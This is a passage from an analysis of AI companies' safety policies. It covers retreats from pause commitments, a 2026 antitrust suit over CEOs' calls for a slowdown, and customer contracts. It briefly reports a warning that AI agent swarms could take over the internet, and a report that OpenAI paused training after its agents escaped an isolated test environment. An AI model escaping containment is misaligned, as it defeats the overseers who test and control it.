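| Company | Position | What it removed or left out | Reasons or context it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, 2025 | Behind the frontier | Thresholds for catastrophic risks | Weak evidence and customers' needs |
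| Naver, 2026 | Behind the frontier | Loss of control and quarterly checks | AI in all its services, and a new law |
| Google, 2025 | Frontier | Vows on weapons and surveillance | Global competition and national security |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Frontier | Promise to pause | Rivals, unclear thresholds and slow governments |

Companies behind the frontier tended to remove hazards from their policies, while Anthropic mostly kept the hazards and weakened its commitments about them. There are exceptions, since Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy, according to Williams and Freund, and Samsung never had a threshold to remove. Still, the pattern suggests that a company's distance from the frontier helps explain which dangers it writes about, while competition does more to explain what it will promise to give up.

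Weakening a promise to pause doesn't show that a frontier developer is less committed to safety than other companies, because hardly any ordinary company has made such a promise. Frontier developers also did better on average in both Wang and colleagues' scores and SaferAI's.

The retreats matter more for the division of labour. A bank can reasonably leave self-improvement to its supplier if the supplier has promised to stop when it cannot control the danger. If the supplier will stop only when its rivals do, the bank is relying on a promise that may never take effect. The bank itself still can't do much about self-improvement, so it has more reason to ask what its supplier would do, and to support laws that bind all developers, than to copy principle 22 into its own policy.

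### The antitrust suit

A race clause calls for cooperation between competitors, which competition law limits. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day.

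Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California. They argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among rivals, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

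The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, or ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to a "shortcut" in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI could "spin out of human control", but argues that private agreements between profit-making companies are the wrong way to prevent it. Blue and Hogan made much the same complaint about Asilomar.

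The evidence of an agreement looks fairly weak. It consists largely of an essay and public replies to it, and American law doesn't forbid rivals from independently reaching the same decision. The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the employees used that statement to ask the government to support a global slowdown, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to such requests. If a court did find an agreement, though, a safety motive might not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

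Principle 5 does not require companies to slow down. They can share test methods and accident reports while each sets its own pace, and the plaintiffs' argument does not seem to rule this out. But a shared standard can also affect speed. If every developer agreed to spend six months testing each model before release, they would be cooperating on safety and slowing down together.

The leading developers say they can pause only if their rivals do, but an agreement to pause could lead to legal action against them. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Fortune, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

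A law that applied to every developer would remove the problem, since no company would need its rivals' consent. Amodei had proposed in June that the government require tests for loss of control and automated AI research. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Strict rules can favour companies that already have large safety teams, but the tests address a hazard that companies have handled badly through voluntary promises.

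A company can still pause alone. On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from an isolated test environment. No one else had to agree, and by the plaintiffs' own account the pause would be legal. But OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong, whereas the pause commitments were supposed to stop developers before that point.

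Customers have more freedom than developers here, because a company and its supplier are not usually rivals. KPMG could decide on its own to buy only from developers that let outsiders test their models before release, and write that requirement into its contracts. This would adapt the race clause to a company that trains no models, since it would make cutting corners less profitable for developers. Few companies seem to have promised anything like it.
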